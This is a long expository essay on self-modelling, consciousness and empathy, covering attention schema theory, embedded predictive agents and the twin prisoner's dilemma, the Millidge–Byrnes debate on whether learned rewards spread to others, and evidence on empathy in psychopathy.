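*Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024), which Graziano co-wrote, summarises the evidence. Modelling one's own attention and modelling someone else's involve overlapping brain systems. Artificial agents with an attention schema can control their attention better. In one experiment, adding a schema helped a lone agent only modestly but greatly improved performance when several agents had to cooperate.

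Critics object that the theory explains why people say they are conscious, but not why they have any experience. Graziano answers that the brain's model makes people believe in an inner experience, and that science needs to explain this belief. A more important problem for the link between predicting others and modelling oneself is that overlapping brain systems don't show which ability came first. Animals could have evolved a model of their own attention to control it, and only later used the model to understand others.

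### Consciousness from conversation

Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, gives social life a larger role. He argues that to stay consistent, you have to model the people you talk to. If you tell a friend that Crete is your favourite island, your friend will notice if you later say it is Hawaii. Your model of your friend has to include your friend's model of you, which may include your model of your friend. He thinks that consciousness arises when people model themselves in the same way, and that social interaction and learning complex sequences may be enough to produce it.

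Agüera y Arcas argues that people need a model of themselves because they are no more aware of most of what happens in their own brains than of what happens in anyone else's. To plan, they have to predict how they will feel about things, and a simplified model of their own mind lets them do it. The novelist George Saunders, whom he quotes, revises a story by imitating himself reading it for the first time, on the assumption that readers will be bored by what bores him. Saunders is modelling himself in order to model others, which makes it hard to say which comes first.

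*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Agüera y Arcas co-wrote, describes the relationship in the opposite direction. In its account of Graziano's theory, the brain models its own attention, partly to control it, and uses this model as a template for modeling others.

The strongest evidence against a purely social origin comes from insects. When the image on a fly's eye shifts, the fly has to tell whether it has turned or something has moved past it. Biologists call sensory changes that an animal causes itself reafference, and a fly would need to distinguish these from outside changes even if it never met another fly. Agüera y Arcas could reply that this is too simple to count as consciousness, but he would then need to explain why a model of one's own mind should feel like anything when a fly's record of its own movements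 does not. He thinks nobody can tell from the outside how it feels.

### Three orders of self

Only some kinds of self-model need other minds. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, distinguish three orders of self. In their example, Bob has only ever seen Alice wear a raincoat when it is raining, and every time he has seen rain, she has been wearing the coat. He wants it to rain, so he forces her at gunpoint to put it on. His mistake is to treat an event he caused as if he had merely observed it. To avoid this mistake, he must distinguish "Alice is wearing a raincoat" from "Alice is wearing a raincoat because of me".

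Bennett and colleagues call whatever distinguishes a particular agent's effects its "causal identity". Bob could have a causal identity for Alice and another for a third person who also puts coats on people. The causal identity that covers everything Bob himself could do is his first-order self. Higher-order selves come from nesting these predictions.

| Order of self | What Alice represents | Animals proposed as examples |
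|---|---|---|
| First | What I do | Housefly |
| Second | What Bob thinks I will do | Cat, dog, raven |
| Third | What Bob thinks I think he thinks I will do | Human, perhaps Australian magpie |

A starving nematode worm moves around more but searches at random, while a bee can return to food it found earlier. Bennett and colleagues take this as a sign that the worm has no self to locate in relation to the food. Ravens show some evidence of a second-order self. A raven that knows another raven is watching may pretend to hide food in one place and then move it somewhere else unseen. The case for cats is weaker, because a cat that hides from its prey may only have learned that prey runs away when the cat is in the open.

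Bennett and colleagues argue that experience begins with the first-order self, so a fly probably has some. They think an animal needs a second-order self to communicate what it is aware of, because communication in the human sense requires predicting what a listener will take you to mean. They disagree with Agüera y Arcas about where consciousness starts, but agree with him that the kind people can talk about depends on modelling other minds.

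They also offer a mathematical argument. It concerns organisms that learn in a particular way, by adopting the least specific rule that fits their experience. Bennett and colleagues prove that this way of learning is the most likely to generalise to new situations, on the assumption that all possible tasks are equally likely. They then argue that such an organism will develop a self of a given order if it meets two conditions:

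- It is complex enough to represent a self of that order.
- It must learn to represent one in order to survive and reproduce.

The second condition assumes most of the conclusion, because if an animal must acquire a second-order self to survive, any animal that survives will have one. The argument mainly adds that an efficient learner will acquire it from as little experience as possible. Bennett and colleagues only sketch the proof. They suggest that hunting, escaping and living in groups create the need for a second-order self, but they don't derive this. Their link between a first-order self and experience is a philosophical claim about what the formal object is, and they don't derive it from the mathematics.

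They suggest that if two animals with second-order selves each know that the other can see through manipulation, pretending to have friendly intentions may not work, and actually having them may be best. They add that deceit can still benefit the deceiver when relationships are brief or one side knows more than the other. So an animal has this reason to want what its partner wants only if it would otherwise get caught pretending.

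### Agents inside the world they predict

Meulemans and colleagues explain why agents that predict each other might need to model themselves. In hide and seek, a monkey that keeps using the hand that has worked so far will soon lose, because its partner is learning too. When others learn, an agent can't rely on past experience and has to predict how they will change.

Besides learning from past rounds, the partner may try to predict what the monkey will do next. To predict the partner, the monkey then has to predict what the partner expects of it. That expectation, if accurate, depends on what the monkey will actually do. The monkey therefore has to forecast its own behaviour as part of the world it is trying to predict.

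The usual theory of reinforcement learning does treat agents this way. A "decoupled" agent considers various hypotheses about its environment and chooses actions as if from outside. An "embedded" agent considers hypotheses about whole universes, each of which describes how the agent itself will act as well as what it will observe. Its forecast is an average over these universes:

probability of an event = sum over universes of (belief in the universe × probability of the event in that universe)

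After every observation and each of its own actions, the agent uses Bayes' rule to shift its belief towards the universes that best predicted that observation or action. An embedded agent can therefore learn about others from its own actions, whereas a decoupled agent learns about its environment only from what it observes.

As an invented example, suppose an agent thinks that two universes are equally likely. In the first, it and its partner each cooperate 90% of the time, and in the second, each cooperates 10% of the time. Within either universe, their choices are independent. Before acting, the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its partner will cooperate. If it cooperates itself, its belief in the first universe rises to 90%, and the chance that its partner cooperates rises to

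0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

If it defects, the chance falls to 18%. Its choice is only evidence about which universe they are both in and has no effect on the partner.

Choices can provide this kind of evidence when agents are functionally similar, meaning that they make decisions in similar ways. Meulemans and colleagues describe two ways for this to happen. Agents may have a common origin, like animals that share genes or AI systems built from the same base model. They may also have arrived separately at the same solution to a problem. The degree of similarity in a universe is

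log₂ [ P(policy and environment together) / (P(policy) × P(environment)) ]

where the environment includes the other agents, and each P is the agent's initial belief. In the example, each universe has a probability of 0.5, while its policy and environment would occur together with a probability of only 0.25 if they were independent. The similarity is therefore log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If it is zero in every universe, the embedded agent behaves exactly like a decoupled one.

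### AIXI and the grain of truth

An agent also needs an initial set of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues build on AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose program is 10 bits shorter gets about 1,000 times as much weight. AIXI updates these weights as it observes the world and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

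This preference for short programs favours functional similarity. Describing a universe with two copies of the same agent takes roughly half as much information as describing one with two different agents of similar complexity, because one description serves for both. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent with this preference always starts out expecting some connection between its own policy and the rest of the world. They also prove that taking such connections into account never makes predictions worse on average across universes, weighted by the agent's initial beliefs. An agent that does so may still learn more slowly in a universe where the others are unlike it.

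AIXI cannot correctly model another agent like itself. It considers only worlds that a computer program can generate, and no program can generate a world containing AIXI, which needs infinite computing power. Two AIXI agents that met would therefore lack what the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called a grain of truth, which means giving the true state of affairs at least some probability. An agent with a grain of truth will eventually predict accurately, even if the world keeps changing, because the evidence keeps favouring the true hypothesis over those that predict something different.

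Adding the missing hypothesis may not solve the problem. If one agent adds the other's policy to its list, its own best policy may change. The other agent's list then lacks this new policy, and adding it may change that agent's best policy too. To escape this loop, the agents need a set of hypotheses that already includes the agents who use it. Researchers found one in 2015 using a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. It avoids paradoxes by sometimes answering at random. Meulemans and colleagues extend this solution to embedded agents and also construct an alternative to the oracle. With either, the agents can come to predict both each other and themselves, at any recursion depth.

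These results are about ideal agents that nobody could build. The agents must also all consult the same oracle, which settles in advance much of what they would otherwise have to work out about each other. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge both limits and don't know how much of the benefit would remain in real systems that only approximate the theory.

The results also don't prove that predicting others requires a self-model. Meulemans and colleagues built self-prediction into their agents. Decoupled agents can also learn to predict each other accurately if they have a grain of truth, which earlier researchers gave them using reflective oracles. Even an embedded agent that plans perfectly doesn't use its forecast of its own actions to make decisions, because it works out the best action at every future step. The forecast is useful to agents that can plan only a few steps ahead and need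 to estimate what they will do after that. Real animals are much more like these agents, so they have a good reason to model themselves, but that doesn't make self-models inevitable.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Embedded agents differ most from decoupled ones when they meet copies of themselves. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an AI agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself and knows this. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

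A decoupled agent treats its twin's choice as fixed, so it defects, as in any single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Its twin does the same, and each gets 1. An embedded agent reasons that its twin will make the same choice it does. It therefore cooperates, because each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

The agent can cooperate even if it isn't sure that it faces a copy. Suppose it thinks there is a probability s that the other player is a copy, and that the player is otherwise a stranger who cooperates with probability c. Then

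expected payoff from cooperating = 2s + 2(1 − s)c

expected payoff from defecting = 1 + 2(1 − s)c

If s is the probability the agent assigns to the other player being a copy of itself, cooperating is better than defecting by 2s − 1, so the agent should cooperate if s is more than 50%. This threshold doesn't depend on how often strangers cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues also consider two copies that meet repeatedly, care only about the current round, and don't know at first that they are copies. Suppose each starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the other is a copy. Each also thinks that, against a player who defects, 1% of strangers would defect forever, half of the rest would stop defecting in the first round, half of those remaining would stop in the second, and so on. At first, both defect. But each round in which they make the same choice is evidence that they are copies,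 so their estimate of that chance rises to 18%, 30%, 45% and then 61%. From the fifth round on, they cooperate. If their initial estimate had been below about 1%, they would have defected forever.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to cooperate with a twin. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action causes, and cooperating doesn't cause the twin to cooperate. Evidential decision theory recommends the action after which the agent should expect the best outcome. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential theory, partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because it suits current AI models, which predict what tends to follow an action. They argue that an agent inside the world can't treat its choice as an intervention from outside, and that ignoring what the choice reveals makes its predictions worse. A causal theorist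 can accept those predictions and still insist that each twin would have received a payoff 1 higher by defecting.

An agent that treats its own actions as evidence can also become trapped. If it believes that departing from its usual behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe, it will never do so, and never find out that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policy, some set of beliefs would make that policy look best. Embedded agents can therefore settle into cooperation or into something much worse, depending on the beliefs they start with.

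Twins can also cooperate without concern for each other. Meulemans and colleagues pose the problem for a purely selfish agent, which ignores the twin's payoff. Suppose instead that an agent values the other player's payoff at a fraction k of its own. Against a player who cooperates, it gets 2 + 2k by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Against a player who defects, it gets 3k by cooperating and 1 + k by defecting. In both cases, it does better to cooperate if k is more than one half. It would then cooperate even with a stranger whose choice was unrelated to its own, while the selfish embedded agent would exploit the stranger.

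### Networks that learn to predict themselves

Modelling oneself may also change what there is to model. Premakumar and colleagues trained neural networks to do an ordinary task and to predict their own activations, the numbers that their artificial neurons produce, at the same time. Training minimised a combined error,

total error = w₁ × task error + w₂ × average of (predicted activation − actual activation)²

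where w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each part. There are two ways to reduce the second part. Training can make the predictions better, or it can make the activations easier to predict. Premakumar and colleagues expected the second to happen too, so that the networks would become simpler.

They tested this on three tasks: recognising handwritten digits, sorting small colour photographs into ten categories, and judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. They measured simplicity in two ways. One was the spread of the weights, or connection strengths, in the network's final layer. If many weights are close to zero, the network makes little use of those connections. The other was the real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many adjustable parameters a network effectively uses. Before measuring, they removed the outputs that predicted activations so that the networks they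 compared had the same shape.

Networks that modelled themselves were generally simpler on both measures in all three tasks. The effective number of parameters usually fell further as self-modelling became more important in training. The spread of weights did the same for digits and reviews, but showed no steady trend for photographs. Self-modelling had little effect on most networks' performance on their main task, though it slightly improved accuracy on film reviews. However, the two smallest digit networks failed to learn to recognise digits properly when Premakumar and colleagues gave self-modelling too much importance.

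Premakumar and colleagues compared the self-modelling networks only with networks that had no extra task. A different extra task might also have made the networks simpler, so the effect may not be specific to self-modelling. Sorting photographs is very different from living in a group. None of the networks had a self-model in the sense of knowing that the activations were its own.

They also propose that an agent that models itself becomes easier for others to predict, and so a better partner. Their example is a pride of lions, in which one lion starts the chase, others steer the prey, and another waits in ambush. This is a conjecture, since no network in the experiment tried to predict another, and a network with simpler internal workings doesn't necessarily behave more predictably. Being predictable would also help an animal only when the others are cooperating with it. A monkey hiding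 a nut from its partner would be worse off if the partner could predict its behavior.

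## Does a reward learned for oneself spread to others?

An agent that understands others through a model of itself may use the same concept of hunger for itself and for them. The monkey with the food has learned from experience that hunger is bad. If it has learned this about hunger in general, and not just its own, it might mind its partner's hunger too, even if natural selection never favoured kindness.

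Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that, in mammals, a reward learned for oneself spreads to others by default. Steven Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that learning would quickly undo this spread. The dispute matters for AI safety because an AI system that learned in the same way might come to care about people without anyone designing it to.

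### One concept for two people

Millidge argues that the brain's world model can represent an enormous number of situations, but the rewards the brain receives are simple signals, such as pain or the taste of food. The brain's reward model therefore has to estimate the value of most situations from their resemblance to familiar ones.

An efficient world model represents an action or a feeling in much the same way, whoever it belongs to. Millidge argues that storing "pain as it concerns me" and "pain as it concerns others" as unrelated concepts would take at least twice the memory and twice the experience. The representations of "I am in pain" and "you are in pain" should therefore be similar. A reward model that has learned to give the first a low value will give the second a fairly low value too. Millidge calls this "proto-empathy". The low value given to your pain is a mistake, since your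 pain doesn't change my reward. Even an agent with purely selfish rewards could make this mistake.

Millidge thinks gut reactions involve a similar mistake. A separate system, centred on the amygdala, learns to predict when the body will need to flinch or flee. When someone else's situation is enough like one's own past pain, this system triggers some of the same reactions. On this view, emotional contagion comes from errors in predicting bodily reactions, and the wish to help comes from errors in predicting reward.

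If Millidge is right, people should empathise more with those who resemble them, and empathy should vary by degrees, because codes can be more or less close together. Empathy should also be widespread among mammals and birds, which he says have this kind of brain. He cites findings that people empathise more with their own group, and less with a species the longer ago its ancestors diverged from ours. But we would expect much the same if empathy evolved to help relatives and allies.

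Millidge also suggests that empathy may grow with the capacity of the world model and reward model, but adds that larger models might draw finer distinctions. This prediction is hard to test, since it would fit either more or less empathy in larger models.

Millidge accepts that people often suppress empathy. In a brain-imaging study he cites, Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents at first responded empathically to both sides, then responded less to the other side and more to their own. He takes this as a sign that empathy comes first and that people learn to inhibit it.

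Millidge doesn't think theory of mind provides any of the motivation to care about others. Any learner with enough capacity and data should come to model other minds, because doing so greatly improves its predictions. The ideal agent AIXI would understand your distress perfectly and use that understanding to exploit you. In his account, concern has to come from the reward model.

### Tofu and feta

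Byrnes compares tofu with feta. Both are pale foods that you can pick up with a fork, so a world model should give them partly similar codes. But once adults who like tofu have tasted feta, they form a separate opinion of it rather than continuing to like it because it resembles tofu.

Byrnes then compares eating tofu himself with watching his friend Ahmed eat it. He should chew only when he is the one eating, and only then does the tofu fill his stomach. A useful world model has to distinguish the two situations, but it can still use the same concept of tofu in both, as Millidge's argument about efficiency requires. The reward model can then learn that one situation is rewarding and the other isn't.

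A very small reward model shows how both arguments work. Suppose the monkey with the food, the watcher, describes every meal by three features: "eating", "self" and "other". Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The watcher predicts

reward = w₁ × eating + w₂ × self + w₃ × other

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ all start at zero. After each meal, it adjusts the weight of every feature that was present:

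new weight = old weight + α × (actual reward − predicted reward)

where α is the learning rate.

At first the watcher learns only from its own meals, each of which gives it a reward of 1. "Eating" and "self" always occur together, so they share the credit equally, and each weight rises to 0.5. The weight for "other" is still zero. If the watcher now sees its partner eat for the first time, it predicts a reward of 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, which is what Millidge calls proto-empathy.

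The watcher then starts to learn from its partner's meals as well. If those meals never bring the watcher a reward, the reward it predicts from them falls to zero, as Byrnes argues. If they bring it a reward of 1 on 30% of occasions, perhaps because a well-fed partner drops scraps, the prediction settles around 0.3.

| What the watcher has learned from | Weight of "eating" | Weight of "self" | Weight of "other" | Prediction for own meal | Prediction for partner's meal |
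|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own meals only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Own meals, and partner's meals that never bring reward | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Own meals, and partner's meals that bring reward 30% of the time | 0.43 | 0.57 | −0.13 | 1 | 0.3 |

The initial 0.5 depends on the starting weights, because the watcher has no evidence yet about its partner's meals. The watcher learns the 0 and the 0.3 from evidence, so it would reach them from any starting weights. With a learning rate of 0.1 and meals that alternate between the two monkeys, the mistaken 0.5 falls to 0.20 after five meals each, 0.09 after ten and 0.03 after twenty.

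Byrnes grants that the case in the first row of the table can happen. A baby who likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but the enjoyment should fade as the baby learns that it feels nothing when other people are hugged. He also grants that the overlap in the world model is permanent, so that thinking about Ahmed's happiness will always activate some of the same neurons as being happy oneself, and that evolution may have built social instincts out of this overlap. He claims only that the overlap doesn't motivate anyone by itself.

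A commenter objected that value sometimes carries over. Someone who enjoys the feeling of a fork sliding into tofu will reasonably expect to enjoy it with feta. Byrnes agreed, but said this works only when the reason for the value carries over too. Someone who picks up tofu because it is tasty has no reason to pick up feta if they dislike the taste. Being punched is bad for me because it hurts, and that reason doesn't carry over when someone punches Ahmed, because it doesn't hurt me.

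### Why doesn't learning remove empathy?

Adults do feel for others, so if Byrnes is right about learning, something must stop learning from removing this feeling. In the comments on Millidge's essay, Byrnes illustrated the problem using chocolate as an example. If my brain predicts a reward when I see you eat chocolate, I get no chocolate, and the error should correct the prediction. He considered three ways to avoid this.

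If the reward model had no information about who is eating, it would have only the "eating" feature in the example. If half of all meals were the watcher's, the model would predict a reward of 0.5 for every meal, even though the watcher's own meals are worth 1. Byrnes thought it would be difficult to hide this information from the reward model.

Alternatively, the brain might favour simple reward models with small weights, as regularisation does in machine learning. Suppose the watcher minimises its squared errors for the two kinds of meal plus the sum of its squared weights. It would then predict 0.125 for its partner's meals, so some spillover would remain, but its prediction for its own meals would fall from 1 to 0.625. With a penalty on the weights one tenth as strong, the watcher would lose much less accuracy, but it would predict only 0.03 for its partner's meals.

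Byrnes preferred a third explanation, in which the brain detects that a thought is about someone else and withholds the error signal. In the example, α would be zero for the partner's meals, and the watcher would keep predicting 0.5.

Millidge answered that some empathy fades. People who often see suffering become less sensitive to it, and he thinks people generally lose empathy with age and experience. Where empathy lasts, he suggested, another part of the brain may check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then supply a real reward or punishment. He described the spillover as raw material from which evolution and learning can build social emotions. Here he concedes a good deal to Byrnes, because lasting empathy would then depend mostly on the added mechanism. Millidge also agreed with other commenters that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect, though he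 hoped designers of AI systems could use it as a starting point.

The spillover may last longer when mistakes do little harm. Byrnes considers a flash at the edge of your vision that has a 2% chance of preceding a blow to the stomach. It makes sense to tense up every time, because fifty needless flinches do less harm than one serious injury. A brain should therefore be slow to unlearn a flinch, and people may go on wincing when they see others get hit. Giving up food to spare someone else pain is a much bigger loss than a needless flinch, so a selfish learner should notice that mistake sooner. Spillover is therefore a better explanation of contagion than of help that requires a sacrifice.

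Even if the spillover lasted, it might not produce concern. One commenter suggested that if your liking for chocolate influences me, I am more likely to conclude that chocolate would be good for me than that your eating it is good, and we may end up fighting over it. Byrnes explains envy similarly. Seeing Sally drink from a juice box reminds him of drinking juice, and he feels frustrated because he has none. The small reward model fits this rather well. The first time the watcher's partner eats, the watcher predicts a reward of 0.5 and gets nothing, which looks more like disappointment than shared pleasure.

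### Innate social drives

If learning removes accidental concern, lasting concern needs its own reward. Byrnes proposed a source for that reward in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He divides the brain into a part that learns almost everything from scratch and a part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that contains innate drives such as hunger. The innate part can't understand a sentence such as "Zoe has lost her job", so Byrnes has to explain how it could react to Zoe's feelings.

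In his answer, seeing a face or hearing a voice sets off an innate signal that one is thinking of another person. For a fraction of a second, the signal draws attention away from one's own bodily feelings. Any feeling the world model represents at that moment is likely to be Zoe's. A predictor that learned about pleasure and displeasure from one's own feelings now responds to hers. The mismatch doesn't correct the predictor, because it learns only while one attends to one's own feelings.

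The innate part then turns Zoe's apparent feeling into a real reward or punishment. Put very simply,

social reward = friendliness × importance × how good the other person seems to feel

Friendliness is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. Importance depends on how strongly the encounter arouses a person emotionally, so a boss's mood usually counts for more than a neighbour's. If Zoe seems to feel bad (−1) and the importance is 0.5, a friendliness of 1 gives a social reward of −0.5, which is compassion. A friendliness of −1 gives +0.5, which is pleasure at her misery. One commenter on Byrnes's earlier essay described feeling this pleasure in strategy games, chuckling at the opponent's imagined dismay after making a late comeback.

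In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides these rewards into four kinds, depending also on whether the other person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to think well of you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

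He also explains why an innate reward lasts when spillover doesn't. If evolution had made only the sight of a spider unpleasant, you could close your eyes and feel better, and you would soon learn not to mind an unseen spider nearby. To prevent this, the brain has to produce a real punishment whenever you believe a spider is close. Similarly, the thought of a friend's suffering can stay unpleasant if it triggers a real punishment each time. In the small reward model, an innate drive of this kind would make the partner's meals truly rewarding, so there would be no error for learning to correct.

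The sympathy reward doesn't always lead to help. It makes a friend's suffering unpleasant, and looking away is often the easiest way to end that feeling. Byrnes notes that people can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, or is doing fine. He thinks the approval reward helps keep people from doing this more often, because people enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion.

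This is still a hypothesis. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes said that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified the neurons that distinguish friends from enemies. He guessed that they are among the hundreds of little-studied groups of neurons in the hypothalamus. He also doubts that psychological experiments could settle the matter, because he finds it easy to explain either result. His proposal is therefore difficult to refute, though recordings from the right neurons might eventually refute it.

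### When another's happiness pays

If your happiness often brings me some reward, I will learn to value it. This is the case in the last row of the small model's table, and it requires neither a lasting mistake nor an innate drive. Zhang and Hackel (2025), in *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, tested this kind of learning in four online experiments with 1,500 adults in the United States.

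Wachtel describes the method in *How the Brain Learns to Care*. Participants watched a cartoon character go through good and bad moments, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle. After each scene, a number on the screen showed what the participant had gained or lost. Some participants gained when the character was happy, while others lost when it was happy and gained when it was unhappy.

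Participants who had gained from the character's happiness later reported more empathy for it in new scenes, even without rewards. They also worked harder for rewards while looking at the character's positive emotions. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, knowing which ones it would like, and sometimes they lost points if they chose a card it liked. Those who had learned to link its happiness with reward were more likely to choose that card anyway, or hesitated longer before choosing another.

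The gift cards are the most informative part because people might report empathy to meet the experimenter's expectations, but choosing to lose points is a more convincing sign that they valued the character's happiness. The new scenes also suggest that participants had learned to value happiness itself, not just a smile or a particular event. But being generous to a cartoon character requires little sacrifice, and participants may still have felt that its happiness was good news for them.

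In *How learning shapes the empathic brain* (2016), Hein, Engelmann and colleagues recruited 40 men in Switzerland and studied their responses to men of Swiss descent, their in-group, and men of Balkan descent, whom many Swiss people viewed less favourably. In a brain scanner, each participant first saw signals that a man from each group was receiving a painful shock. The left anterior insula, an area involved in feeling and observing pain, responded more strongly when the man was Swiss.

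The participant then expected 20 shocks himself. On each trial, another man could give up five Swiss francs to spare him, and did so 15 times. Half the participants had a helper with a typical Balkan name, and half had one with a typical Swiss name. Afterwards, they watched two new men, one of them Balkan, receive shocks. Participants with a Balkan helper now responded more strongly to the Balkan man's pain than before, although this man had never helped them. Participants with a Swiss helper showed no such change.

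Hein and colleagues explain the difference by surprise. Their learning rule is

change in expectation = 0.3 × (outcome − expectation)

where the outcome is 54 for help and 6 for no help, and the first expectation is the participant's initial impression of people from the helper's group. Suppose one participant starts with an impression of 25 and another with 35. The first act of help raises their expectations by 8.7 and 5.7, so it has more effect on the one who expected less. If the help continues, the first participant's next three changes are 6.1, 4.3 and 3.0.

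The brain's response to these surprises, particularly in the first five trials, predicted how much each participant's response to Balkan men's pain increased. Hein and colleagues say the response in the first five trials accounted for 62.5% of the variation in this increase, but the standardised coefficient they report, 0.63, corresponds to only about 40%. They found the link after one or two acts of help, though they warn against relying too much on the exact number.

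In these results, one person's kindness affected participants' responses to someone else in his group. A learner that treats "Balkan" as a feature would generalize in this way, much as the watcher first applies what it knows about "eating" to its partner. But a stronger response in the insula isn't the same as concern, and Hein and colleagues didn't test whether the participants became more willing to help. All the participants were men, and only 20 were in the experimental group.

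People can also learn empathy without being paid for it. *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* (2024) found in three studies that watching a stranger's empathic reactions to pain could raise or lower the observer's own empathy, depending on how the stranger reacted. People whose empathy ratings rose also became more willing to give up time to help someone.

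### Learned matching

Cecilia Heyes thinks that the tendency to catch others' feelings is also learned. In *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018), she distinguishes this automatic process, called emotional contagion, from the controlled processes that interpret others' feelings. She argues that contagion develops through "learned matching". This extends the associative account of mirror neurons, in which a monkey learns to link the sight of a grasp with its own grasping.

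For example, a distressed baby cries and hears its own cries. After many repetitions, the sound of crying alone may cause the baby some distress, even when it comes from another baby. Parents give a baby the same kind of training when they copy its smile, because the baby sees a smile while feeling happy. Events that make several people happy or afraid at once also provide this training, since each person sees the others' expressions while having the same feeling.

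Heyes and Millidge both think that contagion needs no special evolved mechanism. Millidge thinks the world model represents my pain and yours similarly enough that my reactions to my own pain carry over to yours automatically. Heyes thinks I must first have seen or heard signs of a feeling while having that feeling myself. If she is right, a child whose parents reliably laughed when it was hurt might come to feel hurt at the sound of laughter. Heyes concludes that empathy is "agile and fragile", because new experience can strengthen or redirect it and social change can break it.

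Learned matching also avoids part of Byrnes's objection. When a baby hears another baby cry and isn't hurt, the link between crying and distress should weaken, but the baby's own crying will keep restoring it. In the small reward model, this doesn't preserve the spillover, because the watcher can tell its own case from the other's. A baby may be less able to do so, and adults may keep reacting because a brief pang does so little harm.

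Critics think that empathy has deeper evolutionary roots. Newen (2026), in *Animal empathy reconsidered*, cites growing evidence for de Waal's view that empathy has a long evolutionary history, including many cases of animals seeming to help one another. Mafessoni and Lachmann also propose that contagion evolved, as a by-product of simulation. Another common argument is that newborn babies often cry when they hear another baby cry.

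None of this rules out learned matching. Associative learning is very old, so animals of many species could learn to match feelings anew in each generation. Even a newborn has already heard itself cry, so it could have learned to link the sound with distress. Better evidence against Heyes would be an animal that catches a feeling from a signal it had never perceived while having that feeling itself. Evolution may also have made some matches easier to learn than others. Michon, Packheiser and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing Positive Affective States Amongst Rodents*, suggest that rodents benefit from responding to others' positive states because those states carry useful information, which may have helped the tendency to persist. If so, selection and learning may have favoured the same behaviour.

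### When the reward stops

Suppose the watcher has learned to value its partner's meals at 0.3, and the partner then stops dropping scraps. In the small reward model, with a learning rate of 0.1 and alternating meals, the value falls to about 0.06 after each has eaten ten more meals, and it keeps falling towards zero. Concern that depends entirely on a link with the learner's own reward should disappear once the learner notices that the link is gone.

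Byrnes expects the same of people. As a child, he learned that it was illegal and dangerous for him to drive, but he started driving without a second thought when he was old enough. Children depend on their parents' health and happiness, and he doubts that this alone would make them care about their parents once they can support themselves. He therefore distinguishes people who are kind because it benefits them, and who may betray you when it no longer does, from people who find your happiness rewarding in itself.

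A commenter on Byrnes's essay replied that kindness nearly always benefits the person who is kind, so people may rarely have reason to unlearn it. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, argued that people who learn that theft and violence don't benefit them come to regard them as wrong. He said they then keep to this principle for a while even if circumstances change, perhaps because others trust people who have real principles. Byrnes answered that people also learn to wear comfortable shoes, but nobody regards this as a moral rule. He thinks some behaviour becomes a moral matter because people have an innate drive to follow the norms of those they admire.

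The experiments don't yet settle whether the effect lasts. Wachtel reports that the emotional link in Zhang and Hackel's experiments "remains strong even after the rewards stop", but doesn't say for how long. A scene without a reward may also be weak evidence that the link has ended, because participants could treat it as a question about the character rather than a round in which they won nothing. Hein and colleagues couldn't repeat their measurements later, partly because the experiment relied on actors and a cover story. They suggest that the effect might last, since relief from an expected harm can have long-lasting effects in therapy.

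A better test would first teach people that they receive a reward when a character is happy, and then show them many happy scenes after which they clearly receive nothing. If they still gave up points for the character a month later, the original reward couldn't easily explain it.

If Byrnes is right about innate drives, some people might pass this test. He suggests that we come to see someone as a friend partly because good things happen when they are around, even just getting food. Their happiness then becomes rewarding in itself. A partner that drops scraps could become a friend this way and remain one after the scraps run out. But if the two later became rivals, the same drive would make the partner's hunger pleasant to see.

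## Can people and animals read another's feelings without caring?

A monkey that recognised its partner's hunger but did not care about it would have cognitive empathy without concern. Psychologists have often described people with psychopathy similarly. Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines callousness, shallow emotions and a tendency to manipulate others, often with impulsive or criminal behaviour. Clinicians diagnose it by scoring a person from 0 to 2 on each of 20 items, and in the United States a total of 30 or more counts as psychopathy. Chang, Tillem and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* that about 1% of the general population and 15 to 25% of adult prisoners meet this threshold.

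The evidence supports only part of the popular view that people with psychopathy read others perfectly well but feel nothing for them. That view would explain how someone can charm a victim and then rob them without remorse.

### How well do people with psychopathy understand others?

*Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. It reports differences between groups as Hedges' g, the gap between their average scores in standard deviations. A negative g means less empathy than the comparison group.

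| Group | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| People with high levels of psychopathy | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| Antisocial groups | −0.43 | −0.11 |

If scores follow a bell curve, −0.40 means the average person with high psychopathy has less affective empathy than about 66% of the comparison group. For cognitive empathy, the figure is about 59%. The popular view is right that the larger gap is in feeling, but there is also a gap in understanding. Both gaps are modest, and about a third of people with high psychopathy would still have more affective empathy than the average person in the comparison group.

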